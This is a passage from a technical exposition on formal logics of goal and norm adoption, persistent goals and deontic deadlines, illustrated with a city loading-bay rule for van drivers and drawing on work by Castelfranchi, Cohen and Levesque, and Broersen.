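Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, observe that work on practical reasoning and planning usually takes such means-end relations as given. Building on von Wright, they ask how an agent comes to judge that an action serves a purpose. In their account, the agent collects relevant cases from its past, generalises from them, and applies the result to the present situation. Driver x might remember that colleagues with clean records kept their permits. Such a judgment is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. If a colleague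 with a clean record loses a permit, x may have to give up the belief that a clean record helps, in which case rule (1) no longer gives x a reason to want one.

Their analysis also brings out two things that INSTR leaves out:

- INSTR(m,p) does not mention an agent. For van Berkel and colleagues, whether an action is a suitable instrument depends on who performs it, so a knife may be a poor instrument for opening a parcel in the hands of someone uncomfortable with knives. The operator BELx records who holds the opinion about m, but not who is able to achieve m. x may rightly believe that a letter in perfect legal prose would help, and be unable to write one.
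- INSTR has no degrees. A knife and a pair of scissors both open the parcel, but the knife may damage what is inside, and van Berkel and colleagues want a logic that can compare the two. Under rule (1) both are candidate goals on the same footing.

Van Berkel and colleagues focus on the connection the agent perceives between action and result, which may not match any physical cause. Rule (1) similarly puts INSTR inside the belief operator, so a mistaken belief about means produces a candidate goal just as a correct one does.

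### Imitating and helping

Rules (2) to (9) apply rule (1) to new goals that come from someone else. They matter for norms because a norm is also something that someone else wants. The derivations only add premises about the other agent.

The first case is imitation. Driver x admires colleague u, who always leaves the bay with time to spare, and x wants to be like u. The formula like(x,u) expresses that wish, and m now stands for "x's van leaves by half past nine".

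1. GOALx(like(x,u)): x wants to be like u.
2. BELx(INSTR(m,like(x,u))): x believes that leaving by half past nine would make x more like u.
3. By rule (1), C-GOALx(m): leaving by half past nine becomes a candidate goal for x.

The second step can be based on what u does or on what x thinks u is trying to do, and the results may differ. If u leaves at half past nine only because u's deliveries are light, a driver who copies the behaviour also leaves then, but one who copies u's aim of finishing the round does not have to.

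Helping works in a similar way. Colleague u wants a refrigerator off u's van by half past nine (f). The van is blocking x's exit, and x wants to be out by ten (e). Because x believes that unloading the refrigerator would contribute to getting out, written INSTR(f,e), f becomes a candidate goal for x too.

This barely counts as help, since x would want the refrigerator moved even if u did not care. More typically, x wants u's goodwill, and moving the refrigerator earns it only because u wants it moved. If u then decides to leave the refrigerator on the van, a driver who wanted goodwill no longer has a reason to move it, but a driver stuck behind the van still does. Rule (1) covers both cases, which differ only in why x believes that f is a means.

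In rule (9) the two arguments of INSTR seem to be in the wrong order. The order matters because INSTR(f,e) makes the refrigerator a means to getting out, while INSTR(e,f) makes getting out a means to unloading the refrigerator. Reversing the arguments in the pattern of rule (1) gives:

GOALx(e) ∧ BELx(INSTR(e,f)) → C-GOALx(f)

This version turns the foreseen effects of x's goals into further goals. Suppose x wants to leave by ten and knows that leaving will free a space for a rival firm's van. The reversed rule gives x the candidate goal that the rival gets a space. People don't form goals that way, and rule (1) doesn't describe them doing so, so the order of the arguments in (9) is most likely a mistake, which can be fixed by swapping them back.

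De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, later gave another formal account of goals that arise from interaction, using a logic of actions and the situations they lead to. They note that agents in goal-driven systems typically need to revise their goals because their situation has changed. In imitation and helping under rule (1), a new belief about u is enough to give x a new goal, even if x's own situation stays the same.

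### The adoption rule

Rule (12) applies the same idea to norms. In simplified notation it is:

BELx(OyX(q)) ∧ BELx(INSTR(OBTX(q),p) ∧ GOALx(p|r)) → N-GOALx(OBTX(q)|GOALx(p|r) ∧ INSTR(OBTX(q),p))

The parts have these meanings at the loading bay:

- BELx(OyX(q)): x believes that the city has issued the norm to van drivers. This is the normative belief.
- INSTR(OBTX(q),p), inside BELx: x believes that the van drivers' fulfilling the norm contributes to the renewal of x's permit.
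- GOALx(p|r), also inside BELx: x believes that x wants the permit for as long as x works the route.
- N-GOALx(OBTX(q)|…): x has the normative goal that the van drivers fulfil the norm.
- The condition after the last stroke: x has this goal for as long as x wants the permit and fulfilment of the norm contributes to it.

The first premise alone does not give x a goal. This reflects the postulate that an autonomous agent adopts a goal only as a means to a goal it already has. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) attributes the principle to Conte, Castelfranchi and their colleagues and applies it to both goals and norms. On this view, a norm is an outside demand. When x learns of it, x knows what the city requires, but whether x should want it too depends on x's other goals.

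One argument for the postulate is that an agent without it would be easy to exploit. If believing in a norm were enough to adopt it, anyone who could make x believe in a norm could give x a goal. The shopkeeper would only need to make the forged sign convincing. Under rule (12), the shopkeeper also needs x to believe that obeying the sign serves something x wants. This protection is limited, because a driver who is anxious about the permit will easily believe that obeying any city sign helps, so the forgery still works on that driver.

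The driver's reasons for adopting a norm can differ from the city's reasons for issuing it. Rule (11), on trusting the issuer, requires x to believe that the city acts for the interests it is supposed to protect. Rule (12) has no such requirement, so x's reasons may be entirely selfish. The city wants the bay clear so that deliveries run smoothly, and x wants it clear in order to get a permit.

The postulate is hard to apply to an agent's first goals, because if every new goal has to serve an older one, an agent with no goals can never acquire any. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* describes programs that start out with no goals, merely following rules, and then discover that their behaviour could be explained as if they had goals. Such a program becomes goal-directed only if it adopts those goals by shaping its later behaviour to fit them. That first adoption can't serve an earlier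 goal, because there is none. A defender of the postulate can reply that it only concerns agents already pursuing something. People presumably start with hunger and a wish for company, and a designer can give a program its first goals. But then the postulate does not explain where goals come from in general.

### The loading bay, worked through

Suppose that twenty van drivers use the bay, and the city has announced that it will renew their permits only if all twenty clear the bay on time. Driver x believes the announcement. The derivation then goes through:

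1. x trusts the city and has seen the sign, so BELx(OyX(q)) is true.
2. x believes that the drivers' fulfilling the norm contributes to the renewal, so BELx(INSTR(OBTX(q),p)) is true.
3. x wants the permit while working the route and knows it, so BELx(GOALx(p|r)) is true.
4. By rule (12), x has the normative goal OBTX(q), that all the drivers fulfil the norm.
5. By rule (18), which takes an agent from the goal that everyone fulfils the norm to the goal of fulfilling it oneself, x has the goal OBTx(q).

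The driver who had read the sign and did not care now has a goal of moving the van, because the driver now has a belief that connects the norm to the permit, even though the sign is the same.

Real cities rarely renew permits this way. More often, an official checks the applying driver's record, so only x's own conduct affects x's permit. Rule (12) still requires x to believe that fulfilment by all of X contributes to p, so does it apply here?

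It depends on whether a means may include parts that don't affect the result. If all twenty drivers obey, then x obeys, and x's record stays clean. In that sense everyone's obedience contributes to the permit, though the other nineteen vans are irrelevant. A test that van Berkel and colleagues use for causal contribution doesn't exclude this. Under that test, a set of actions contributes to the resulting state only if that state would have been different without the set. If none of the twenty drivers obeyed, the permit would be lost, so their combined obedience passes.

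If INSTR allows such idle parts, rule (12) applies but gives x too broad a goal, namely that every driver clears the bay. By rule (1), anything that contributes to that goal becomes a candidate goal, such as knocking on other drivers' windows at five to ten. A driver who only wants a clean personal record has no reason to do this. If INSTR doesn't allow idle parts, rule (12) doesn't apply, and a driver with an excellent reason to obey gets no normative goal from it.

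A third policy causes a different problem. Suppose the city renews all the permits if at least eighteen of the twenty drivers obey, and x is confident that the other nineteen will. Everyone's obedience contributes to the permit, so rule (12) gives x the goal that everyone obeys, and rule (18) gives x the goal of obeying too. But x's own obedience makes no difference to the permit, so a driver who reasoned directly from rule (1), with OBTx(q) as the means, would find no reason to move the van.

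| City's policy | Does everyone's obedience serve p? | Does x's own obedience serve p? | Does x get the goal of obeying by rules (12) and (18)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew all permits only if all twenty obey | yes | yes | yes |
| Renew each permit on the driver's own record | only because it includes x's | yes | depends on INSTR |
| Renew all permits if eighteen obey, and x expects the other nineteen to | yes | no | yes |

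In the last row, the rules derive a cooperative driver from purely selfish premises, which is suspicious. Each step looks instrumental by itself: x's obedience is a means to everyone's obedience, since "everyone" includes x, and everyone's obedience is a means to the permit. But x wants everyone to obey only for the sake of the permit, and the permit does not depend on x's obedience. Rule (18) therefore gives x a goal that the autonomy postulate, applied strictly, does not support.

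Writing OBTx(q) in place of OBTX(q) in both the premise and the conclusion of rule (12) handles all three policies correctly from the selfish driver's point of view:

BELx(OyX(q)) ∧ BELx(INSTR(OBTx(q),p) ∧ GOALx(p|r)) → N-GOALx(OBTx(q)|GOALx(p|r) ∧ INSTR(OBTx(q),p))

One argument for keeping the original version is that the city directs the norm at all the van drivers, and someone who accepts it as a norm often minds when others ignore it. A driver who obeys and resents the van that stays until eleven has a goal about all of X. The corrected rule describes someone who treats the norm as a private arrangement with the city. A full account probably needs both versions, with the choice depending on what x cares about.

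### Beliefs about one's own goals

In rule (1), x's goal is outside the belief operator, so x has to have the goal. In rule (12), the goal is inside the operator, so x has to believe that it has the goal. The two rules fit together only if x is right about its own goals.

Nothing in the axioms for belief guarantees that. Axioms 4 and 5 of KD45 make x right about its own beliefs, and they don't mention goals. Two further axioms would close the gap:

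- GOALx(p|r) → BELx(GOALx(p|r)): whoever has the goal believes that they have it.
- ¬GOALx(p|r) → BELx(¬GOALx(p|r)): whoever lacks the goal believes that they lack it.

The second axiom also ensures that x never believes that x has a goal that x lacks. Suppose x did not want the permit but believed that x did. By the second axiom, x would also believe that x did not want it, and axiom D rules out such contradictory beliefs. With both axioms, GOALx(p|r) and BELx(GOALx(p|r)) are true in exactly the same cases, so either can replace the other in a rule.

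The four-world model of the loading bay happens to satisfy both axioms. Its goal worlds are the same from every starting world, so x has the same goals in every world that x considers possible and can't be wrong about them. Models in which goals vary from world to world need an explicit condition to satisfy the axioms.

The axioms are reasonable for a program that keeps its goals in a list it can read, but doubtful for people. Suppose driver x tells everyone, and sincerely believes, that x wants to keep the route, but has long since stopped caring and never files a form or answers the city's letters. Under rule (12), x still forms the normative goal of clearing the bay, because x believes that it serves one of x's goals. Under a version with the goal outside the belief operator, x does not. The condition after the stroke in rule (12) also makes the normative goal last for as long as x wants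 the permit. Since x does not want it, the goal expires as soon as it forms.

The simplest remedy is to take GOALx(p|r) out of the belief operator in rule (12), as in rule (1). An agent's goals then guide it even if it is unaware of them. However, x may adopt a norm without being able to say why, as many people do, and this would be inconvenient in a program that has to explain its decisions.

### What the rule leaves open

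Rule (12) is an implication from left to right only, so it gives sufficient conditions for x to adopt a norm but does not exclude other ways of adopting one.

The autonomy postulate says that x adopts a norm *only if* doing so serves one of x's goals. Rule (12) does not state this postulate, which needs an implication in the opposite direction. If x has the normative goal OBTX(q), then x must have some goal to which it believes OBTX(q) is a means. An agent that adopts every norm it hears of, whatever it wants, still satisfies rule (12), because the rule's conclusion is true of this agent whenever the premises are. Testing a program only against rule (12) therefore could not distinguish a blindly obedient program from an autonomous one.

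Adding the reverse implication as an axiom would fix this. But the 1998 paper has other rules for adopting norms, and each would then have to depend on one of x's goals.

Rule (13) concerns norms that x thinks ought to exist. Suppose x has long believed that someone should stop vans from standing in the bay all morning. When the city puts up the sign, x doesn't need a permit as an incentive to adopt the norm, because x already approves of its purpose. This case can be made to fit the postulate if x wants the bay to be available to everyone. The drivers' fulfilling the norm is then a means to that goal, and rule (12) covers the case with "the bay is available to everyone" in place of p.

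An agent can approve of a norm without having the goal of obeying it. The driver who always arrives at five past ten thinks that the norm ought to exist, but wants it only for others. A rule that derives a normative goal about all the drivers from "this norm ought to exist" describes this driver well, but rule (18) then wrongly adds the driver's own obedience. The free rider therefore poses the same problem here as under the eighteen-driver policy.

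Rules (16) and (17) let x copy another agent's adoption of a norm. For example, x adopts the ten o'clock rule because x believes that colleague u has adopted it. Under rule (15), x copies only u's belief that the norm exists. Many people copy both at once when they join a workplace, but a person can copy the belief without the adoption, as when a new driver learns from u that the rule exists and also notices that u ignores it.

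Copying another agent's adoption of a norm seems to avoid the postulate, since x needs no opinion about what the norm is good for. The imitation rules offer a way to reconcile copying with the postulate. If x wants to be like u, or wants to be accepted at the depot, then sharing u's normative goals is a means to that. It is unclear whether x has such a goal in every case of copying. A defender of the postulate can always suppose one, but if no evidence could count against the supposition, the postulate has very little content.

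Copying can also leave an agent with a goal that serves none of its other goals. Suppose u adopted the norm to protect a permit, and x copies u but neither has nor wants a permit. If u later loses interest in the permit and stops obeying, whether x should stop too depends on whether x's goal is tied to u's adoption of the norm or to u's reason for adopting it. A driver who copies without asking doesn't know that reason.

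Finally, under rule (18), an agent x who wants every member of X to fulfil the norm also wants to fulfil it itself. Whether this inference needs its own rule depends on how the logic treats X. If X is a fixed list of names that includes x, then x fulfils the norm in every world where all members of X do, so any goal operator that obeys axiom K yields the result without rule (18).

If X is a description, such as "whoever drives a van in this city", the inference can fail for the same reason it did for the city's goals, because x may be a baker rather than a driver in some of x's own goal worlds. Cohen and Levesque's realism would exclude those worlds, so rule (18) would follow from x's belief that x is a driver. Rao and Georgeff's logic allows those worlds, so rule (18) has to be an extra assumption there.

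### One norm at a time or all together

Rule (12) includes one norm and one benefit, but no costs. Agent x therefore forms the normative goal even if clearing the bay contributes only a little to a permit that x hardly cares about and makes x miss the most important delivery of the week. x considers the costs only later, when deciding whether to act.

In *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004) describe agents that consider the disadvantages of norms when deciding whether to adopt them. When an agent joins a society, it adopts, all at once, every norm addressed to it. In one example, a software agent that wants information from a private database has to agree to confidentiality and copyright norms before it gets access.

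Before joining, the agent makes two lists. One contains those of its goals that would benefit from the society, through norms that favour it or through rewards. The other contains those of its goals that its new responsibilities would hinder. A function, imp, gives each set of goals a whole number for its importance, given the agent's current motivations. The agent joins if

imp(goals that benefit) ≥ imp(goals that suffer).

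López y López and colleagues call this the social satisfaction condition. They write that the benefits must be more important than the harm, but their formula also holds when the two are equal. They do not explain how to calculate the numbers.

Suppose the city runs the bay as a scheme that drivers may join. Members get a permit, but must clear the bay by ten and sweep the kerb on Fridays. For x, the permit has an importance of 6. Membership conflicts with two of x's goals, a long coffee break and an early finish on Fridays, which have a joint importance of 4. Since 6 is greater than 4, x joins and adopts both norms.

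Under rule (12), x would consider the sweeping norm separately. If the city takes permits away from members who don't sweep, then sweeping contributes to keeping the permit, and x adopts that norm too. If the city never checks, sweeping serves none of x's goals, and x has no reason under rule (12) to adopt it. The two accounts therefore differ most over norms that an agent can ignore without losing anything. López y López and colleagues count such norms as adopted because they came with the package. Rule (12) is closer to how a calculating driver would think. Adopting norms as a package is more like how people usually join a club, since few members read every rule.

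Adopting norms as a package also changes how the autonomy postulate applies. The agent still acts only for its own goals, but it uses them to choose the society, not to justify each norm separately.

### Why an adopted norm may still go unfulfilled

When x decides whether to comply, the normative goal is one of several goals x might pursue. Driver x may fully intend to clear the bay and still be there at half past ten for ordinary reasons.

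Suppose a hospital needs the last box on the van, and unloading it takes until ten past ten. x still has the goal of obeying the city, but delivering the box matters more, so x finishes unloading.

*A conflict between norms.* The depot's instruction to stay until the van is empty is also a norm, and x may have adopted it to keep the job. x then has one normative goal of leaving by ten and another of staying, and acting on either violates the norm behind the other. Rule (12) can produce both goals, so N-GOAL, like C-GOAL, can't obey axiom D.

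If the engine dies at a quarter to ten, x can no longer do it. But x still wants the same things, and rule (12) does not require x to be able to do it.

An agent x can decide to comply with a norm and still violate it because of a mistake about the facts. For example, x acts on the normative goal but misses the deadline because x's watch is slow.

Before ten o'clock, x may also lose the reason for obeying. If x hears at nine that the city has abolished permits, fulfilling the norm no longer contributes to anything x wants. In that case, x violates a norm that x adopted earlier but no longer holds as a goal.

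López y López and colleagues argue for agents that can violate norms because norms, although they prevent conflicts between agents, also cause some. An agent's own goals may conflict with a norm, the norms of one society may conflict with one another in some situations, and an agent may belong to several societies. Other researchers had proposed agents that always put society's goals first, but López y López and colleagues prefer agents that decide on the basis of their motivations and may choose to accept the punishment. An agent that always puts society first also could not choose when the city and the depot demand opposite things, since each acts for a society to which x belongs.

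They also allow norms to have exceptions, so some apparent violations don't count as violations. If the rule exempts vans that are delivering medicine, the driver with the hospital's box hasn't violated it. The formula OyX(q) has no place for an exception, so anyone using it has to build the exemption into q or treat the driver as a violator with a good excuse.

How sharply adoption differs from compliance depends on when the agent decides whether to follow the norm. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), which concerns systems of interacting agents, puts the steps in the same order as the 1998 rules. An agent first adds the norm to its beliefs, then reasons about whether the norm is valid and applicable and whether adopting it is useful. Some agents reason this through once and then follow the norm wherever it applies, while others repeat the reasoning each time they have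 to act.

The second kind of driver makes the two decisions almost as one. Every morning at a quarter to ten, x considers whether clearing the bay still helps with the permit and whether anything else matters more that day, and so decides both what to want and what to do. But a driver who decided once, in January, can be late in March and still have the goal of being on time.

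## How do the formulas say when a goal is achieved, kept or dropped?

A driver who adopted the ten o'clock rule in January still has the goal in March only if nothing has ended it. BEL, GOAL and O describe a single moment, so they cannot express this on their own. Cohen and Levesque's 1990 logic can express it because each of its possible worlds is a course of events with a past and a future. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) sets out that logic in full and describes its known faults.

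### A vocabulary for time

Six expressions cover most of what is needed:

- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment.
- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U s, "p until s": s becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that. A weaker "until" also allows s never to come true, in which case p stays true forever.
- DONE(a): action a has just happened.
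- LATER(p): p is false now but will be true, which is ¬p ∧ ◇p.
- BEFORE(p,s): if s ever becomes true, p becomes true no later than s does.

DONE applies only to the latest event. Suppose x drives out of the bay at 9:40 and then drinks a coffee. DONE(drive out) is true just after x leaves, but false once x has finished the coffee, because drinking it is then the latest event. The statement "the bay is clear", however, can stay true all day.

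GOALx(p|r) means that agent x has the goal p for as long as r is true. This is a weak "until", so x keeps the goal forever if r never becomes false.

### Achieving and maintaining

Cohen and Levesque define an achievement goal as a goal that something become true which the agent believes is not true yet:

GOALx(LATER(p)) ∧ BELx(¬p)

An agent x with a maintenance goal wants p to stay true, which is written GOALx(□p). Obligations can also be for achievement or maintenance. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), an achievement obligation requires something to be true at least once while the obligation is in force, and a maintenance obligation requires it to be true at every instant.

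The sign at the loading bay is meant to require drivers both to clear the bay and to keep it clear. A driver who leaves at 9:50 and returns at 10:05 has achieved a clear bay but failed to maintain it.

Some systems have only achievement goals. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, presents one of these, the programming language GOAL, in which an agent cannot have as a goal anything it believes is already true. This suits one-off tasks better than norms. If x arrives at nine and finds the bay already clear, x cannot have a clear bay as a goal, however firmly x has adopted the rule. But x still wants the bay to stay clear, and may not believe that it will. *Goals in Agent Systems*, by van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), brings the common goal types under one definition, with a single scheme for adopting, pursuing and dropping them.

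Adding time also removes some apparent conflicts. De Boer and colleagues point out that an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the movies, since it can do one after the other. Likewise, x can want to use the bay and want to be out of it, because GOALx(◇p) and GOALx(◇¬p) are compatible even under axiom D. The conflict between the city and the depot remains, because their demands concern the same ten minutes.

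### Persistent goals

An achievement goal may vanish a second after it forms. Cohen and Levesque therefore define a persistent goal, P-GOALx(p), which has three parts:

1. GOALx(LATER(p)): x wants p to become true.
2. BELx(¬p): x believes that p is not true yet.
3. BEFORE(BELx(p) ∨ BELx(□¬p), ¬GOALx(LATER(p))): before x drops the goal, x comes to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

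Rao and Georgeff call an agent of this kind fanatically committed. A driver with a persistent goal of clearing the bay has to keep it even after losing all interest in the permit. The relativised version adds a reason r and a third way out:

BEFORE(BELx(p) ∨ BELx(□¬p) ∨ BELx(¬r), ¬GOALx(LATER(p)))

So x may also drop the goal on coming to believe that r is false.

The definition only restricts when x may drop a goal, but two of the three beliefs force x to drop it. Cohen and Levesque assume realism, so every goal world is one that x believes possible. If x believes that the bay is clear, then it is clear in every goal world. But LATER requires that it not be clear yet in any of them, so x can't keep the goal. The belief that the bay will never be clear ends the goal in the same way. The belief that r is false doesn't force x to drop the goal. A driver who no longer needs the permit may drop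 the goal or keep it out of stubbornness, and satisfies the definition either way.

This differs from GOALx(p|r), which ends as soon as r is false, whether or not x has noticed.

If the engine dies at a quarter to ten and x concludes that the van will never leave, x no longer has the persistent goal. The definition has another gap here, because nothing in it restores the goal if the engine starts again five minutes later. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007) deals with this case by letting agents readopt goals that they had believed impossible.

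Persistence is also not the same as trying. Cohen and Levesque assume that no one persists forever, so x drops every such goal sooner or later. Suppose x has a persistent goal that the bay be clear, is never wrong in believing it clear, and will not come to believe it impossible before dropping the goal. Then:

1. At some point x drops the goal.
2. Before that, x believed that the bay was clear or that it never would be.
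3. The second is ruled out, so x believed that the bay was clear.
4. x is never wrong about this, so the bay was clear.

In Munindar Singh's version of the objection, which Creel reports, Helmut Kohl reaches the top of Mount Everest because someone else persistently wants him there. Singh attributes this result to the assumption that no one persists forever, which fails to exclude endless procrastination, and to the lack of a principle that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Creel replaces the assumption with more limited ones. A persistent goal of fulfilling a norm therefore does not yet amount to compliance, which needs a link from the goal to an action.

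Singh also objects that x cannot intend to repeat an action it has just performed, because x must believe that the object of a persistent goal is false. This matters for rules that apply every day. Creel answers that agents intend actions for their results. A farmer who has just raised alfalfa can intend to raise it again for a new harvest. Similarly, once x has cleared the bay on Monday, that goal ends and x needs a new one for Tuesday. Either x forms a new goal each morning, with the date in its content, or x has one standing goal that the bay be clear by ten every day, which x never comes to believe it has achieved.

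### Who has to know?

A persistent goal ends when x *believes* that it has been achieved, even if x is wrong. Castelfranchi uses a stricter notion, OBTAIN, in a footnote about adopting someone else's goal. OBTAIN(y,p) implies that p is true and that y believes it, which is the simple definition of knowledge as true belief. His basic definition of adoption is that x has the goal p relative to x's belief that y has the goal p, so x wants p "since and until" y does. He notes that this might also cover imitation, where x wants the same thing as y, and therefore suggests replacing p with OBTAIN(y,p), so that x wants y to get what y wants.

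OBTAIN and the 1998 operator OBT have similar names but different meanings. OBTx(q) means that x fulfils the norm, whatever anyone believes. OBTAIN(y,q) means that the bay is clear and the city knows it, no matter who cleared it. If a tow truck clears the bay while a warden watches, the city has obtained q, but x has not fulfilled the norm. If x leaves at half past nine and no one checks, x has fulfilled the norm, but the city has not obtained q.

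Suppose the city renews each permit based on the driver's record. Then the city's belief that x cleared the bay, BELy(OBTx(q)), contributes to x's permit, but clearing the bay unseen does not. Rule (12) does not include this belief. Including it would be awkward, because rule (1) would then also make a forged record a candidate goal.

### What happens when the city repeals the rule

Rule (12) gives x the normative goal

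N-GOALx(OBTX(q)|GOALx(p|r) ∧ INSTR(OBTX(q),p)).

The condition for keeping the goal, written after the stroke, consists of x's relativised goal of getting the permit and the link between obedience and the permit. The norm itself, OyX(q), appears only in the premises of the rule, where it helps to create the goal. Yet Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum write in their prose that an agent may drop a normative goal when the norm changes.

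The difference often doesn't affect the outcome. If the city repeals the ten o'clock rule and the permit office stops looking at departure times, obeying the rule no longer helps a driver get the permit, and the goal ends for that reason. But suppose the permit office never updates its forms and still rewards drivers who leave by ten. Driver x reads about the repeal, still wants the permit and still works the route. Everything after the stroke remains true, so under the formula x still has a *normative* goal, although x knows that the norm no longer exists. x can sensibly go on leaving by ten, but this is now an ordinary goal under rule (1), like filing the renewal form.

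The obvious repair adds OyX(q) to the condition. That makes the goal disappear at midnight, when the council votes, even if x hears nothing for a week, which is the fault of rule (11) in reverse. Putting the norm inside the belief operator avoids this:

N-GOALx(OBTX(q)|BELx(OyX(q)) ∧ GOALx(p|r) ∧ INSTR(OBTX(q),p))

Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption has the same form, since it ties the adopted goal to a belief about what the other agent wants. INSTR arguably belongs inside the belief operator too. Otherwise x loses the goal as soon as the permit office changes its policy, even if x doesn't know about the change.

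If the added condition is BELx(OyX(q)), the goal ends as soon as x hears an unreliable rumour of a repeal and becomes unsure whether the norm still holds. Under Cohen and Levesque's escape clause, x may drop the goal only after coming to believe that the reason for it is gone. That result requires the condition ¬BELx(¬OyX(q)), which says that x does not believe the norm has gone. The second condition seems closer to how careful drivers behave, since few would risk a fine because of a rumour.

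The repaired rule also gives sensible results when the city changes the deadline. If the city moves it from ten to eleven, x stops believing in the ten o'clock norm and drops the old goal. If the city moves it to nine, x keeps the old goal, because a bay clear by nine is also clear by ten, and whatever follows from an obligatory sentence is obligatory too. Keeping the old goal does no harm, since x fulfils the old norm by fulfilling the new one.

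All of this requires obligations that can change over time. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) provides them by treating obligation as a "fluent", a property that can change from one situation to the next, so a repeal can be treated like any other action.

The table compares the four kinds of goal. In each row, x knows what has happened, and the reason in the second column is that x wants the permit.

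| What happens | Persistent goal | Persistent goal with a reason | Rule (12) | Rule (12), repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drivers have fulfilled the norm | ends | ends | continues | continues |
| They can never fulfil it | ends | ends | continues | continues |
| x no longer wants the permit | continues | may end | ends | ends |
| The city repeals the rule, but early departures still help with the permit | continues | continues | continues | ends |

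Even the repaired rule lacks the two conditions under which an agent drops any persistent goal. The simplest full version is a relativised persistent goal whose reason includes the norm, the permit and the link between them.

OBTX(q) is weaker than a shared commitment, even though it is about all twenty drivers. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) argue in *On Acting Together* that members of a team have to be aware of, and care about, the state of the group's effort as a whole. Even under the repaired rule, a driver who learns of the repeal first loses the goal and can let the other nineteen go on hurrying.

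### Deadlines

So far, q has meant "the bay is clear by ten o'clock". From here on, q means "the bay is clear" and d is the deadline.

Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, argues that achievement obligations are close to meaningless without a deadline. His example is an obligation to stop smoking at some time in the future. No smoker can violate it, because the smoker can always claim that they will stop later. The formula O(◇q) has the same defect, since a driver still in the bay at midnight can promise to leave eventually.

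He considers the objection that someone can violate an open-ended duty by making it impossible to fulfil, for example by burning a library book they have a duty to return some day. He accepts the example but replies that it relies on a contrived reading of the duty, which surely requires bringing the book back and not merely refraining from burning it. Nor can anyone violate a duty to give up smoking in this way, because no one can make giving up impossible. In practice, then, an open-ended duty needs a point at which not having fulfilled it counts as a violation.

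Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, introduced the operator O(q ≤ d), which means that q has to become true before d or at the same time. Their logic has branching time, so one moment can have several possible futures. Let E stand for "in some possible future" and viol for "there is a violation now". Without the strategies that Broersen added in 2006, the definition comes to this:

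O(q ≤ d) = ¬E[(¬q ∧ ¬d) U (d ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬viol)]

The formula means that in every possible future where d arrives and q has not been true at any moment up to then, a violation occurs.

A deadline may never come if it is an event instead of a fixed time. Suppose the city changes the rule on the sign so that vans must clear the bay before the street-sweeping machine arrives, which is normally at ten. At nine, x's van is in the bay.

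| Timeline | 9:30 | 10:00 | Rest of the day | What O(q ≤ d) requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fulfilled | van leaves | machine arrives | | nothing more |
| Violated | van still there | machine arrives, van still there | | a violation at ten |
| Deadline never reached | van still there | machine has broken down | van stays, machine never comes | nothing |

In the third timeline, x blocks the bay all day and violates nothing, which is acceptable if sweeping was the only point of the rule. Broersen gives a case where this result is clearly right. Dutch drivers must indicate before they turn, so a driver who never turns never has to indicate. But this result also lets x avoid the duty by delaying the machine, for example by parking across the gate of its garage. Broersen therefore uses "deadline" only for a condition that the agent cannot put off forever, such as a time on the clock.

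A worse consequence is that if the machine has been scrapped, the formula holds whatever q is, because d is true in no possible future. By this definition, x then ought to paint the van purple before the machine arrives. The formula also holds if q is already true. To avoid these results, Broersen requires that the agent be able to fail. In the simplified notation, this adds E[(¬q ∧ ¬d) U (d ∧ ¬q)], meaning that in some possible future the deadline comes before q is true.

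*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) goes further by requiring in its definition that the deadline eventually come and that no new violation of the norm occur before then. So x has no obligation in the third timeline. A drawback is that one norm can't produce two obligations with different deadlines at the same time. A tenant is not yet obliged to pay June's rent while an earlier deadline is still ahead, and x could not be obliged on Monday morning to clear the bay both that day and the next.

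Neither definition captures the sign's full purpose, because q only has to be true once. If the bay is empty for a minute between two vans at 9:15, O(q ≤ d) is fulfilled for the day. The city also needs a maintenance obligation, which Broersen shows how to express with the same operator. If s is "it is six in the evening", the duty to keep the bay clear until six is O(s ≤ ¬q), which means that six o'clock has to come before the bay is blocked.

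### After the deadline

Broersen proves that an obligation O(q ≤ d) stays in force until q or d becomes true. It no longer holds after the deadline. Once ten o'clock has passed, no possible future contains a failure to meet that deadline, so the version of the obligation that requires the agent to be able to fail is false. A van that stays until eleven violates the norm only once, at ten, and the extra hour does not add to the violation.

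A notation with a trigger makes the start of the duty explicit as well as its end. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes one variant, O(a < q < d), in which the obligation to do q before d depends on a. Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos, in *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, put the trigger in front and name the parties. In letters that fit the loading bay, their formula is

a : Oʸₓ(q|d)

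This means that once a has happened, x owes it to y to achieve q before d. For example, a could be "x's van enters the bay". The stroke now introduces a deadline, whereas in O(q|c) it introduces circumstances.

Their rules work step by step:

- When a is true, the obligation is in force.
- While neither q nor d is true, it stays in force at the next moment.
- When q or d becomes true, it ends at the next moment, unless a is true again.
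- If d is true and q is not while the obligation is in force, there is a violation at that moment.

The trigger handles daily rules because each arrival in the bay creates a new obligation. Oren and colleagues give goals a trigger too, so x's goal can restart in the same way. They assume that every deadline eventually occurs, which rules out the third timeline. This assumption is harmless for clock times but too strong for deadlines that depend on sweeping machines.

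Oren and colleagues give the example of a student who borrows a library book and has to return it by week two, but wants to keep it until week three. Under their rules, the violation occurs only in week two, although their description of the example also counts the later states as violations. The rules are more reliable than the description here, because Oren and colleagues compare courses of events by counting violations and consider only models in which that count is finite.

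In *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), an obligation can have a start time, a deadline or both. One without a start time, such as a patient's duty to sign a discharge form before leaving hospital, is in force until it expires at its deadline. One without a deadline never expires, as in Broersen's example of the smoker.

For a library, expiry at the deadline is the wrong result. From week three on, the student has no duty to return the book and does so only because they already planned to. To keep a late borrower bound, the library has to issue a second obligation that takes effect when the first is violated.

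## What wrong conclusions do the simple operators give, and how are they repaired?

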